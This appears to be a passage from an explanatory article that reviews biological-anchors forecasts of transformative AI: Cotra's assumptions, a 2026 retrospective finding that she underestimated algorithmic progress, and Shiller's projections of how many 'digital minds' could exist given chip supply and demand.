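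Companies have since trained models with hundreds of times more computation than the central estimate for a human lifetime. These models do much more than those of 2020, but they still can't do everything people can. This is evidence against the simplest version of the anchor, in which 10^24 FLOPs would be enough with existing methods. It is weaker evidence against Byrnes's analogy, because a brain may have a better learning algorithm than any programmers have written.

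A single lifetime of computation may also be too low an estimate for rare skills. Tens of thousands of children might study Go seriously for every one who becomes a world champion. Counting 10,000 of their lifetimes gives 10^28 FLOPs.

### Whether compute can date the software

A more basic objection is that the availability of affordable hardware is weak evidence of when anyone will know how to use it. Carlsmith accepts this objection to forecasts based only on the FLOP/s needed to run a brain-like system. He thinks estimates of the computation needed for training partly address it, because training uses computation and data to produce software that nobody would otherwise know how to write. They don't fully address it because they assume that the training method works and that the necessary data exist.

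Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, rejected Cotra's method. He distrusted the anchors and expected new ideas to make the calculations irrelevant, not just make existing methods more efficient. He also argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, finds that no such break has occurred. Progress has mostly come from more compute and steadily better algorithms, as Cotra assumed. But the essay concludes that Yudkowsky was broadly right to expect AI sooner than she did.

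### What went wrong with the 2052 forecast

According to the retrospective, Cotra's forecast date was too late mainly because she underestimated algorithmic progress. She had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual rate was about 200%. Her forecasts of spending and chip prices were fairly close.

Cotra's main source on algorithmic progress was a study of image recognition by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that the computation needed to match a 2012 network fell by a factor of 44 in seven years, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers couldn't directly measure their progress towards it. Later research found much faster gains on harder tasks, where easy improvements remained. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other major input.

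Unlike an error in the estimate of the brain's computing power, an error in a growth rate compounds. After six years, growth of 200% a year gives a total about 150 times larger than growth of 30% a year.

Effective compute would have to grow by 11.5 orders of magnitude to get from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOPs in 2020 to the medium-horizon median of 3 × 10^34. At the 3.6-fold annual growth Cotra expected, that takes 21 years and gives 2041. At 10.7-fold annual growth, the rate the retrospective takes from John Crox's 2025 review, it takes 11 years and gives 2031. The ten-year difference comes from the growth rates. A tenfold error in the brain figure would move the date by about two years at the slower rate and one year at the faster rate.

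Crox reviewed Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which also allows for AI speeding up AI research. Its median forecast was 2043, or 2030 with newer data from Epoch AI.

Other inputs can also push the date later. In the XPT, a forecasting tournament on risks to humanity, forecasters with strong track records estimated future compute prices and spending. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that Cotra's model with their inputs gives about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When asked directly, the median forecaster gave 3.75%, so most of them evidently doubted something in the model besides its prices and spending.

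None of this confirms the brain figure. Transformative AI as Cotra defined it has not arrived, so nobody knows how much training it takes. Even its arrival in 2030 would be weak evidence for 10^15 FLOP/s, because small errors in the growth rates could offset a tenfold error in the brain figure.

### Counting digital minds

In a January 2026 paper, Shiller uses the estimate to project how many "digital minds" there might be in the coming decades, rather than when AI will reach some level. He counts an AI system as a digital mind if it has enough of certain traits, such as lasting goals, a stable personality and general intelligence, to be a natural candidate for moral consideration, whether or not it is conscious.

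One of his two approaches predicts demand for digital minds in roles such as virtual friends and office workers. The other projects the supply of AI chips and divides part of their capacity by an amount of computing power per mind, for which 10^15 FLOP/s is a convenient unit. Together, the approaches suggest that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, with an uncertainty of several orders of magnitude.

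Shiller expects demand to limit the number of digital minds more than computing power does. Whether that is right depends partly on how much computing power each mind needs. At 10^15 FLOP/s each, a hundred million minds running at once would need 10^23 FLOP/s, the peak output of about 140 data centres with 40,000 Rubin chips each, which would use 14 gigawatts. At 10^17 FLOP/s each, the same number of minds would need 14,000 data centres and 1,400 gigawatts, and computing power could easily become the limit.

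A brain-sized unit may also be too large, because Shiller's criteria don't require a system to match a person at every task. Kimi K2.5 can hold a short conversation with one user on about 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s, so the same chips could run about 300 times as many virtual friends built on it as brain-sized units. A count can also be based on AI models, without an estimate of the brain's computing power. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an estimate that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist. This is an upper bound that assumes they run on cheap models, and many of them might have too few of Shiller's traits to count as digital minds.
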